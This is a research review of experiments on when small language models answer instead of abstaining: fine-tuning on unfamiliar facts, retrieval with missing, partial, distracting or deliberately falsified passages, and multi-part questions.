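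People or larger models write the answers used in instruction tuning, and these answers include facts that the model being trained has not learned. Suppose one training example pairs a question about when the Tarrow Bridge opened with the answer 1934, but that fact was not in the model's pretraining data. The model cannot recall the year, but training still makes it more likely to give a specific one. After thousands of such examples, the model may give specific answers to questions of this form whether or not it has any basis for them.

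Several researchers had conjectured this by 2023. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested part of the conjecture on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question repeatedly, with different sample questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. Then they trained the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

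The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and as it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell. In a linear fit, the drop was 8.3 percentage points when the model had learned every fact in a training set of only unknown facts. Accuracy fell most on facts that the original model had reliably recalled. After training on unknown facts alone, the model got only 56% of these right if it had memorised the training set, compared with 96% if training stopped early. But Gekhman and colleagues measured the loss of existing knowledge, which can happen without a model becoming less willing to abstain.

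Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, come closer to over-answering. They propose that a model learns a "blind guess" from the training examples it has no knowledge of. Because it can't work out the right reply to each one, it can best reduce its loss by learning the mix of replies that suits all of them together:

blind guess = the single distribution of replies with the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar examples

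When the model meets an unfamiliar question, it falls back on the distribution of answers it learned from unfamiliar training examples. To test this, Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On new questions, the model's predictions drifted towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

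They also trained the model on short trivia questions with three different sets of labels. The model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model instead abstained more often as questions became less familiar. The third set had as many "I don't know" labels, but assigned at random, and the model trained on it learned to abstain, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

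A further experiment connects this to the grading argument by showing that the reward changed whether one 7-billion-parameter model guessed or abstained. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, and gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earned −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also earned −3, and abstained on them when abstaining earned 0.

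Work from 2025 and 2026 has complicated the lost-knowledge explanation. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compare three possible causes: training might teach the model to answer regardless of what it knows, new facts might use up limited storage, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers.

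The size of the damage depended heavily on the names. With a million realistic names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points from its peak, but with random identifiers it fell by no more than 4. Names of intermediate realism, tested with 10,000 facts, caused intermediate losses. The names should have made little difference if the damage came from learning to answer regardless or from a shortage of storage. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is a main cause.

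This weakens Gekhman and colleagues' result as evidence that models learn to answer without the relevant knowledge. It does not refute Kang and colleagues, because Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model used to answer correctly. A model could forget a fact through interference and separately learn never to abstain. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts, which looks more like a general push towards answering. The paper also reports that including a small number of known facts late in training reduces the problem.

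These experiments were all closed-book, but the reasoning should also apply when the model is given documents. If a training example pairs the correct answer with documents that don't contain it, perhaps because of a failed search during data collection, the model is trained to produce an answer that its input does not support.

### Arguments from size

A small model stores fewer facts, so it more often lacks the information it needs when it answers from memory. The mismatch between its training data and its knowledge makes this worse, because the same instruction-tuning set contains more unfamiliar examples for a model with 1 billion parameters than for one with 100 billion. The mismatch could be considerable if a large model wrote the answers.

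Limited memory can also lead a model to treat false statements as true. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) treats a model as a device with limited memory that must accept true facts and reject a vastly larger number of false ones, and proves that it will tend to accept many of the false ones. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) summarises the memory required as the smallest possible divergence between the scores of facts and non-facts. For a model that accepts every true fact and a share ε of false ones, this is log₂(1/ε) bits per fact.

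With 10 bits per fact, such a model would accept about one false statement in 1,000. With 5 bits, it would accept one in 32, or about three of the 99 wrong years for each bridge. But these figures apply to random facts held in memory, and a passage in the input takes up no storage in the parameters.

For document questions, the relevant weakness is in comparing the question with the evidence. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of their bound for poor models that uses the lowest Is-It-Valid error rate any setting of the parameters could achieve. Their example is an old type of model that sees only the previous two words. It cannot tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the word that determines the answer comes before those two, so it must be wrong at least half the time. A small modern model is far more capable, but it may still fail to connect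 the details in a passage, and the theorem doesn't establish how many parameters are enough.

OpenAI argues the opposite in its post, suggesting that a small model may sometimes recognise what it doesn't know more easily than a large one. Its example is a question in Māori. A model with no knowledge of the language can admit this straight away, whereas one that has learned a little must work out how confident it should be. OpenAI adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

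The claim is only about what can happen, and the example is an easy case because the model doesn't know the language at all. Over-answering from documents usually involves near misses such as the Tarrow distractors, where nothing indicates that the model can't answer the question. Calibration in the theorem's sense isn't sufficient, since the imitator in the first table was calibrated but almost always wrong when it gave a year. To abstain well, a model needs a useful estimate of its confidence and must act on it.

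Measurements of confidence fit this distinction. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) finds that smaller models rank their answers by reliability about as well as larger ones. Yet *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that typical stated confidence stays between 0.80 and 1.00 at every model size while accuracy rises with size, so the smallest models are the most overconfident. *Second Guess* (2026) likewise describes calibration as generally improving with scale. A small model could therefore have a usable signal of its own reliability and still answer too readily. According to *Know2Guess* (2026), parameter count alone does not explain such behaviour, because tuning and output rules also matter.

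### Predictions that experiments can test

1. Training only on answers should remove most abstention, even from a model that abstained before. If Kang and colleagues are right, the model should still answer when a question is wholly unfamiliar, with a reply typical of its unfamiliar training examples.

2. Rewarding "unknown" should restore abstention, and a larger penalty for errors should restore more of it. The labels or rewards must track what the particular model can support. Scattering "unknown" at random should reduce answers to answerable and unanswerable questions alike.

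3. If discrimination is limited, restoring abstention should leave many false abstentions. Models A and B in the previous section both had a d′ of 0.61. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, a penalty large enough to bring their over-answer rate down to 10% would make them abstain on about 75% of answerable questions. With a d′ of 2, the figure would be 24%.

4. If small models over-answer only because they remember less, the gap between sizes should disappear when the documents concern invented things, such as the Tarrow Bridge, that no model can remember. Any gap that remains must come from how the models read the evidence or how readily they answer.

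## Experiments that remove, thin out or falsify the evidence

To test how evidence affects a model's decision to answer, an experimenter can keep the question fixed and change the documents. In an earlier, less controlled approach, Joren and colleagues took the documents that a search or dataset supplied, then sorted the questions by whether those documents were sufficient to answer them.

### Sorting questions by whether the text suffices

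Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort about 1,450 questions automatically. They prompted it to list the points a reader would have to settle, including hidden assumptions and arithmetic, and to resolve each one before giving a verdict. Human experts labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts without using the reference answers, and Gemini's verdicts matched 93% of their labels. Checking only whether the text contained the reference answer matched 81%.

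Joren and colleagues used three question sets. The provided text was sufficient to answer 77% of questions in FreshQA, where people had picked the source pages, and about 45% in MuSiQue and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts.

Supplying documents made the large models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 19%, and GPT-4o only from 34% to 31%. Some of this fall is desirable, because many of the documents contained the answer. More worryingly, Google's Gemma 2 answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones, as Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*.

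That comparison probably overstates the harm done by the documents, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those with insufficient supplied text, which may be harder. This version of Gemma 2 also has 27 billion parameters, well above the limit for a small model.

Joren and colleagues conclude that larger models do well when the text is sufficient but often give wrong answers instead of abstaining when it isn't, while smaller models make errors and abstain even with sufficient text. On MuSiQue questions with sufficient text, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were right 83% of the time and Gemma 23%. With insufficient text, GPT-4o was right 61% of the time and Gemma 10%. A large model that often answers without sufficient text can therefore make fewer errors than a small one that does the same, because it can fill more of the gaps from memory or by inference.

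On the 115 hand-labelled pairs, Gemma's main weakness seems to have been in using good evidence. When the text was sufficient, Gemma was wrong on 25% of questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 14%. When the text was insufficient, Gemma abstained on 56% and was wrong on 35%, while Gemini abstained on 50% and was wrong on 40%. There were only 52 insufficient pairs, so these last differences are too small to rank the models. Long inputs may be part of Gemma's problem, since Joren and colleagues attribute its better accuracy on HotpotQA to that dataset's shorter texts.

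The one model under 10 billion parameters in their study is Mistral 7B, and it did not show the same pattern.

| Mistral 7B | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, closed-book | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| MuSiQue, with documents | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| HotpotQA, closed-book | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| HotpotQA, with documents | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

Documents reduced Mistral's wrong answers on both sets, and on HotpotQA it abstained slightly more with documents than without, but it still answered far too often. Joren and colleagues don't split Mistral's results by sufficiency, so only a minimum can be worked out from the totals. The text was insufficient for 55% of the MuSiQue questions, and Mistral abstained on only 12% of the full set. Even if every abstention fell on a question with insufficient text, Mistral answered at least 79% of those questions. Memory can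 justify few of these answers, since Mistral got only 6.6% of the questions right without documents.

### The same questions with four kinds of evidence

Sorting questions afterwards leaves open whether the evidence or the questions caused the difference. Setiawan avoids this in GRAB-RAG, a benchmark from August 2026 that puts the same question to a model with different passages. All three models tested are small: Phi-4-mini with 3.8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Setiawan used them frozen, in versions compressed to about 4 bits per parameter. Each question comes with five passages in one of four mixtures:

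- *Supportive*: gold passages only, repeated to fill the five places.
- *Degraded*: three places filled with gold passages and two with distractors.
- *Missing*: five distractors.
- *Misleading*: one gold passage with a false answer planted in it, and four distractors.

The program that plants the false answers takes replacement names of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset. It moves years by 10, 20 or 30, and changes other numbers by roughly 10% to 30%. It replaces every mention of the true answer and rejects the edit if that answer still appears. The program produced misleading passages for 202 of 500 questions from Natural Questions and 330 of 500 from HotpotQA. These questions are easier than the rest, since with gold passages the models' exact-match scores on them were 23 points higher for Natural Questions and 11 points higher for HotpotQA.

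One question asks who sang "I'm gonna run away from you". The gold passage names Tami Lynn, born in 1942 in the Gert Town district of New Orleans. The misleading version changes the name to Anne Archer but keeps the birth year and district. Nothing in the altered sentence looks wrong, and the four distractors contain no other answer. In the version without the evidence, the model receives five distractors and no singer's name to copy.

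Setiawan compares five policies for deciding whether to answer.

1. The *baseline* prompt tells the model to answer using only the supplied passages.
2. The *explicit instruction* adds that the model should abstain if the passages do not contain enough information.
3. The *reasoning* prompt asks the model to analyse step by step whether the passages are sufficient.
4. The *conflict check* starts with the explicit instruction, asks the same question closed-book, and abstains if the two answers disagree.
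5. The *entailment check* also asks the question closed-book, but gives that answer to a separate language model trained to detect contradictions. It abstains if any passage contradicts the closed-book answer.

The table gives the share of questions answered under each policy, averaged over the three models and two question sets.

| Policy | Missing | Misleading | Supportive | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
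| Baseline | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Explicit instruction | under 1% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 79.0% |
| Reasoning | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 76.0% |
| Conflict check | under 1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 32.9% |
| Entailment check | under 1% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 41.3% |

The models rarely answered when the evidence was missing. Under the explicit instruction, no model answered more than 1% of the questions on either set. Under the baseline, Phi answered 27% on Natural Questions, but every other rate was below 4%. These rates are very low for small models, and tests of complete search systems find much higher ones. Setiawan's required "answer or abstain" field may account for some of the difference.

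Across the three models and two sets, the explicit instruction turned 378 answers on supportive passages into abstentions. By exact match, 205 of the baseline answers had been wrong and 173 right, though exact match also counts some near misses as wrong. Phi accounts for most of the drop in coverage. Given only gold passages, it answered 56% of Natural Questions items, compared with 89% for Llama and 91% for Qwen.

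### What misleading passages do

When a misleading passage replaced one of the distractors, answer rates rose for every model, question set and policy. Under the explicit instruction, the average was 41.6%, with a wide range.

| Model | Question set | Missing | Misleading | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Natural Questions | 1.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | HotpotQA | 0.0% | 13.6% | 59.4% |
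| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 0.0% | 74.3% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 0.9% | 27.9% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 0.0% | 71.3% | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.0% | 19.4% | 84.6% |

Under the explicit instruction, 63% of answers to misleading evidence repeated the name or number planted in the passage, and only 3% gave the true answer. The rest matched neither, though some may still have come from the passage. The scorer counts a reply as repeating the planted answer only if it contains the whole answer, so a partial match such as "Archer" would not count.

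Random variation in the replacements explains little of this. When Setiawan repeated the procedure for Llama on Natural Questions with a different random seed, every answer rate changed by at most 2.3 percentage points.

The models answered far fewer misleading questions from HotpotQA than from Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that changing one fact in a multi-step question can break the chain of reasoning, which a model may detect as an inconsistency. A simpler explanation is that many of the misleading HotpotQA questions also lack part of the evidence. Each HotpotQA question has two gold passages, but the misleading version includes only one of them, altered, along with four distractors. A model could reasonably abstain because of the missing evidence, without detecting the false information. Natural Questions items have a single gold passage, so they better isolate the effect of false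 information.

On that cleaner test, the models showed some caution. Each model's answer rate was 16 to 19 percentage points lower with misleading passages than with degraded ones. This comparison is rough because the degraded rate covers all 500 questions, while the misleading rate covers only the 202 with a usable edit. But those 202 questions are easier, so the models would probably have answered a larger share of them without the falsehood.

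Under the baseline prompt, Llama was much better at detecting that an answer was absent than that one was false. It answered 95.8% of Natural Questions items with degraded evidence, 3.0% with missing evidence and 82.7% with misleading evidence. This gives a d′ of 3.6 for telling degraded from missing evidence, but only 0.8 for telling degraded from misleading evidence.

### Why step-by-step reasoning and closed-book checks helped so little

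The reasoning prompt lowered the average answer rate on misleading passages from 41.6% to 37.8%, and nearly all of that drop came from Phi. On Natural Questions, Phi's rate on misleading passages fell from 43% to 26%, but its rate on degraded evidence fell almost as much, from 59% to 43%, so it was answering less often in general. Llama's rate on misleading passages did not change on Natural Questions and rose from 28% to 31% on HotpotQA.

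Setiawan concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning offers little protection, but the output format makes this a weak test. The output constraints require the model to write its decision ("answer" or "abstain") first, then the answer, then a confidence score, and the reasoning last. The written reasoning therefore cannot inform the decision, whatever the prompt asks for. Putting the reasoning first might give the same result, but GRAB-RAG does not test this.

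The conflict check attacks the problem from a different direction, by comparing the passages with the model's parametric memory. For the Tami Lynn question, suppose that the model reads the altered passage and answers "Anne Archer". What happens next depends on its closed-book reply:

- If the reply is "Tami Lynn", the answers disagree and the system abstains.
- If the model abstains closed-book, or gives a confidence below 50 out of 100, the system keeps "Anne Archer".
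- If the model confidently names some other singer, the system abstains, although the model's memory was no better than the passage.

Confident errors of this last kind make the check discard correct answers too. The system would throw away "Tami Lynn" even when the passage was genuine. The check reduced the share of questions answered to 13.3% with misleading passages, but it also reduced the share answered with supportive passages from 79.3% to 33.4%. It discarded half of the correct answers that the explicit instruction had produced with supportive passages. Lowering the word-overlap score required between the two answers from the standard 0.8 to 0.2 did not solve the problem. The system then answered 17% of questions with misleading passages but still only 46% of those with supportive ones.

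The check sometimes had almost no closed-book answers to use. Phi abstained on 95% of HotpotQA questions when it had to answer without the passages, so the system nearly always kept the answer it had drawn from them, and the rate on misleading passages fell only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

The entailment check did better, though less so when distractors were present. On Natural Questions, it made Llama better at separating good passages from false ones, with a d′ between degraded and misleading evidence of 1.01, compared with 0.66 for the explicit instruction. The conflict check made Llama answer less often without improving this separation (d′ = 0.57). However, Llama answered only 33% of questions with degraded evidence under the entailment check. Setiawan suspects that the contradiction detector treated some harmless distractors as contradictions.

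To test how much of the false abstention came from Llama's faulty recall, Setiawan gave the detector the true answer in place of Llama's closed-book guess, which no working system could do. False abstention on supportive passages fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the answer rate on misleading passages barely changed, from 7.4% to 6.9%. The detector could find the planted falsehoods when given the true answer, but Llama usually could not supply it.

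### Is answering from a false passage over-answering?

GRAB-RAG counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure. One can object that a reader with one fluent false passage, and nothing that contradicts it, has no reason to abstain. Someone who knows nothing about 1960s and 1970s soul music would read the altered passage and say "Anne Archer". Under Joren and colleagues' definition, text can be sufficient for a false answer, which supports the objection.

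GRAB-RAG's explicit instruction is to use only the supplied passages and to abstain if they do not contain enough information. The altered passage does contain enough information. A model that abstained because of what it had learned about Tami Lynn in training would therefore be breaking the instruction to use only the passages, but GRAB-RAG would count the abstention as correct.

Memory, the most obvious other basis for doubting a misleading passage, would have given the models little help. Closed-book, they answered only 12.0% of the questions with misleading passages correctly, and the highest figure was 32.7%, for Llama on Natural Questions. A reader who abstained whenever Llama's memory supplied the true answer, and trusted the passage otherwise, would still answer about 67% of the misleading questions. Llama, under the explicit instruction, answered 74%. On this reckoning, most of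 Llama's apparent failure is what a sensible reader with a poor memory would do.

Closed-book accuracy does not measure everything a reader might know. One edit that Setiawan rates as fluent says that Jaime Jarrín, a baseball broadcaster, became President of India in July 2017. A reader could find this absurd without being able to name the real president. Some of the broken edits are even more obvious, such as one that replaces an empire with a brewery. But another fluent edit moves Mount Etna's last eruption from 2017 to 1997, and nothing in the text indicates that the date is wrong.

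If models could easily detect the clumsy edits, removing those edits should raise the answer rate. In the audited sample, the average rate over all five policies rose only slightly, from 33.0% to 34.1%, after Setiawan removed the broken edits. The remaining sample still included awkward passages with leftover clues, so this result does not establish how the models would respond to flawlessly edited passages.

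The objection therefore holds for most of the cases. Repeating a planted answer is better described as misplaced trust in a source than as over-answering when the supplied text supports the answer and nothing in the model's memory contradicts it. If the task allows the model to use its memory and it can recall the true answer, its evidence is contradictory and its response should at least mention the conflict. That applies to roughly one case in eight. The HotpotQA cases need separate treatment because answering without the second gold passage may be over-answering whether or not the first has been altered.

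"Anne Archer" is still a wrong answer to a user, but the distinction matters because the remedies differ. More caution about insufficient evidence will not help when a false passage seems sufficient. Detecting the error requires information from elsewhere, and Setiawan suggests running a second independent search or checking whether passages agree.

When passages contradict one another, the reader can see that something is wrong. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a benchmark that includes this case, the Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (Hantian Zhang and Wentai Wu, 2026). It grades evidence on five levels instead of two, including partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer. Zhang and Wu report that models over-answer when the evidence conflicts. If nothing in the text shows which side is right, this is over-answering in the strict sense, unlike repeating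 a single false passage.

### When part of the evidence is present

Real searches often return only some of the evidence a question needs. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) examines such cases using MuSiQue questions that depend on three paragraphs. An invented example is "What is the population of the town where the designer of the Tarrow Bridge was born?" The first paragraph names the designer, the second names the town, and the third gives its population.

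Li and colleagues replace each supporting paragraph they remove with a distractor, so the model always receives three paragraphs and their number doesn't show how much evidence is missing. The only exception is a version with no paragraphs. In one prompt, they ask the model whether it should answer now or seek more information, and they use the probability it assigns to answering as its confidence. Separately, they have it answer the question ten times and count how often it is right. Before any extra training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence rose with each supporting paragraph. With the first two paragraphs of a three-step chain, its confidence was 0.71, but only 6% of its answers were correct.

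In the Tarrow example, a model in this position has been given the designer and the town but not the population. The figure of 0.71 suggests that it treats progress towards an answer as the answer. Unlike ordinary distractors, the two paragraphs are useful, which makes this case harder than GRAB-RAG's missing evidence.

The pattern reverses when the last paragraph is present but an earlier one, which supplies a link in the chain, is missing. Qwen's success rate was then high. A model that sees a population figure can often guess that it is the one the question asks for. The guess is usually right, even though the text hasn't established that the town is the designer's birthplace. Scoring only correctness would miss this kind of over-answering.

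A medical case shows that the 9-billion-parameter model's confidence can depend little on the decisive fact. A two-day-old boy has green vomit and a swollen abdomen and has not passed stool. The correct diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, a lack of nerve cells in part of the bowel.

| Evidence supplied | Confidence | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| History only | 0.96 | 2 |
| History and X-ray | 0.99 | 4 |
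| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 10 |

The X-ray shows an obstruction, but only the biopsy identifies its cause. The model's confidence was already near its maximum before it was given the biopsy result.

Li and colleagues also measure how closely changes in confidence follow changes in success when they add evidence to the same question. On MuSiQue, the correlation was 0.34 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.36 for Qwen3.5-9B, where 1 would be perfect, so both models' confidence contained only a little information about whether the new evidence helped. Qwen3.5-4B's probability of choosing to answer was higher for a correct reply than for a wrong one about 78% of the time. When the model had to state its chance of being right as a number, this fell to 60%.

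### Questions with several parts

The documents may also cover only some parts of a question. The model should then answer those parts and abstain on the others, but a single score for the whole reply cannot show whether it did. Mohammadi's small pilot study (November 2026) scores each part separately. It has five scenarios about UK immigration, studying abroad and software, each with a three-part question. Six versions of the reference text cover one, two or all three parts.

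In one scenario, a user asks whether they must pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether it covers their family. One version of the text says that visa holders pay the surcharge and that their dependants are entitled to the same healthcare as they are. A model may easily infer that healthcare is free for the whole family, but the text doesn't support this, because it doesn't say what the entitlement is.

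Mohammadi tested Llama 3.1 8B and a larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, five times on each of the 30 cases. The basic prompt called the text "your reference material" without telling the model to stay within it. A second version added one sentence telling the model to answer only from the text and to say when the text did not cover part of the question.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Basic prompt | With the added sentence |
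|---|---|---|
| Makes a claim on a part the text does not cover | 90% | 6% |
| Fails to answer a part the text covers | 1% | 7% |
| Answers a covered part but adds an unsupported claim | 26% | 8% |

The added sentence reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's claims on uncovered parts from 71% to zero, without making it withhold any answers that the text supported. Llama, the smaller model, also became more cautious, but it withheld a few supported answers.

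The same Llama model answered fewer than 4% of questions with missing evidence under GRAB-RAG's baseline prompt, compared with 90% under Mohammadi's basic prompt. GRAB-RAG's prompt restricts the model to the supplied passages and requires it to choose between answering and abstaining. Mohammadi's prompt does neither, and a user who asks about visas might welcome a correct fact from the model's memory. The 90% is therefore better read as what Llama does without such instructions than as behavior that instructions can't change. The two studies also use different kinds of question, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

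With the added sentence, Llama's remaining claims on uncovered parts came mostly from two scenarios. It made a claim on 16% of the uncovered parts in the healthcare scenario and 13% in one about automating job applications. It made none in two others. Each figure is based on only about 40 judged parts, so the differences between scenarios are uncertain.

The errors that remained despite the instruction were often small exaggerations of the text. "Most programmes require 6.5" became a flat statement that the required English score is 6.5. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a simple "no" when the question was whether bots are allowed. A reader who trusts the system because it cites its reference material would have no reason to doubt such an answer.

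These exaggerations are also hard to count. The first judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, found unsupported additions in 8% of Llama's answers to covered parts, while a stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found them in 19%. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with the first judge on 20 and the stricter one on 22. Most of the disagreements were about whether an answer had added something to the text. The judges' figures for claims on uncovered parts were much closer, at 6% and 9%, so the added sentence has a large effect whichever judge does the scoring.

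## Experiments that add distractor documents

Search programs return distractors because they rank passages by how closely each one matches the topic of the question, and a passage can match the topic without containing the answer. A dense retriever, a common kind of search program, uses a neural network to turn the question q and each passage d into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

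score(q, d) = q · d

This sum doesn't test whether the passage answers the question, and neither does BM25, an older method that scores shared words. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks for the colour of Napoleon's horse. A passage about the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse is closely related to the question but doesn't help answer it.

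Cuconasu and colleagues also measured how often search found the answer in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The ten highest-ranked passages included the answer's text for 61% of questions when they used Contriever, a dense retriever, and for 67% when they used BM25. For the remaining questions, all ten passages were distractors.

Distractors can lead a model to answer when the gold passage is missing and it should abstain, but they can also make it answer incorrectly or abstain needlessly when the passage is present. If adding distractors to gold passages lowers a model's accuracy, the score alone does not show whether the model gave more wrong answers or abstained more often.

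### Four small models with and without distractors

Rajapakse and de Rijke tested four frozen models on four question sets before trying to improve one of them with a new training reward. BioASQ and PubMedQA are biomedical, BeerQA requires combining facts from Wikipedia, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions whose reasoning steps are unstated. The table gives averages over the four sets and three prompts.

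| Model | Correct abstention, distractors only | Accuracy, gold passages only | Accuracy, gold passages plus distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 52.0% | 48.4% | 41.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.8% | 35.7% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.7% | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 74.9% | 40.1% | 33.6% |

When given only distractors, the models failed to abstain correctly in a quarter to a half of cases, despite instructions in the prompt to do so. Some of these failures are formatting errors rather than over-answering, because the scoring program reads only the text between the answer tags and counts any untagged abstention or correct answer as a failure. Results on StrategyQA suggest that this rule lowers scores considerably. Guessing yes or no should be right about half the time, yet no model scored above 46% with gold passages. Gemma scored 14%, so most of its outputs must have been abstentions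 or unusable.

StrategyQA also explains why Gemma seemed to benefit from distractors. Gemma's score rose from 14% to 29% on StrategyQA, fell from 34% to 23% on PubMedQA, and barely changed on the other two datasets. StrategyQA has only 229 of the more than 17,500 questions but makes up a quarter of the average. When it is excluded, distractors lower Gemma's average from 43% to 40%, in line with the other models.

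Rajapakse and de Rijke report needless abstention only for Llama. Adding distractors to the gold passages raised it from 9.9% to 17.0%, an increase more than twice the drop in accuracy, so Llama's wrong or unusable outputs fell from about 47% to 43%. On PubMedQA, needless abstention rose from 10.8% to 29.2%, which also exceeded the drop in accuracy. On BeerQA, it rose by only 2.4 points while accuracy fell by 5.4, so more than half of that loss came from wrong or unusable answers.

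If every output except an abstention counts as an answer, Llama answered 83% of the time when the gold passages were included with the distractors and 37% of the time when the gold passages were missing. That gives a d′ of about 1.3, so the model partly distinguished prompts with the evidence from prompts without it.

Some of the apparent over-answering may be legitimate. Rajapakse and de Rijke exclude the gold documents when they choose distractors, but they describe no check that the remaining documents lack the answer. Chandradevan and colleagues found that the answer's text often remains after this kind of removal. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, use a handbook of criminal law and guard against this problem by excluding every passage from the same group of sections as the gold passage.

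### Questions a model can already answer

Documents can also make a model fail to give an answer that it could have recalled from memory. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested for this in five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. Pandey first asked four of them 1,000 questions closed-book, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA. A question was "known" to a model if the model's answer exactly matched the correct one, and "unknown" otherwise. The models then answered again, once with the results of a dense search and once with a passage containing the answer's text placed first. The main results cover the 756 questions for which Pandey could find such a passage.

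| Exact match | SmolLM2 360M | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, dense search | 0% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown, answer-bearing passage | 0% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Known, dense search | 0% | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Known, answer-bearing passage | 0% | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

The three Qwen models lost between 42% and 64% of the answers they had known. SmolLM2 lost all of its known answers, but there were only 11 of them. By definition, scores on known questions start at 100% and can only fall, while scores on unknown questions start at zero and can only rise. To find the overall effect of adding documents, Pandey weights the two changes by the share of questions in each group:

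net change = share unknown × gain on unknown − share known × loss on known

Qwen2.5 7B knew 18.5% of the answers, which gives:

- Dense search: 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 percentage points
- Answer-bearing passage: 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 = 11.9 − 7.7 = +4.2 percentage points

On these figures, the model would have done better without the search. This conclusion is fragile, because the net change with dense search would be zero if the gain on unknown questions were 11.6 points instead of 8.0. A more lenient scoring rule might close much of that gap, though it would also accept some of the closed-book answers that exact match rejected. A smaller test is consistent with Pandey's calculation. On 200 Natural Questions items, Llama 3.1 8B, running uncompressed, scored 24.0% closed-book and 17.5% with dense search.

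Most of the dense searches returned only distractors. The top 20 passages contained the answer's text for 38% of Natural Questions items and 31% of HotpotQA items. Pandey's combined figure of 22.9% appears to average in a third question set, for which no search found the answer. The default prompt told models to answer "based on the provided context", so a model was following instructions if it knew the answer but abstained because the passages lacked it. Pandey's method still counts that abstention as a lost answer.

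The instruction doesn't seem to be the main cause, at least for Qwen2.5 3B. Pandey also gave that model a prompt that let it use its own knowledge if the documents didn't help. The model scored 12.5% on 200 questions, compared with 12.0% with the default prompt and 19.5% with no documents.

Pandey concludes, on weak evidence, that below 7 billion parameters the presence of documents causes the harm, regardless of their quality. The conclusion rests on finding no significant difference between the losses with answer-bearing passages and with ordinary search results. But the comparison included at most about 90 known answers for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 136 for the 3-billion one, too few to detect a moderate difference. Both models also kept 7 to 8 points more of their known answers when they had the answer-bearing passage.

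### How well small models use a good passage

Pandey's 14.6% is hard to reconcile with the results from GRAB-RAG, a benchmark in which Setiawan varied the evidence for each question. With gold passages and the baseline prompt, the three models tested scored between 53% and 73% exact match. One of them was Qwen2.5 7B, which Pandey also tested, and both studies compressed it to 4 bits per parameter.

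Part of the gap arises because the figures cover different questions. The 53% to 73% covers only the easier questions that Setiawan could turn into misleading versions. Across all the GRAB-RAG questions, the models answered about 92%, and 57% of those answers were exact matches, so they got roughly 52% of the questions right. Pandey's 14.6% excludes the questions whose answers the model already knew. Including those questions gives 0.815 × 14.6 + 0.185 × 58.4, or about 23%. The fairer comparison is 23% with 52%, still a large difference.

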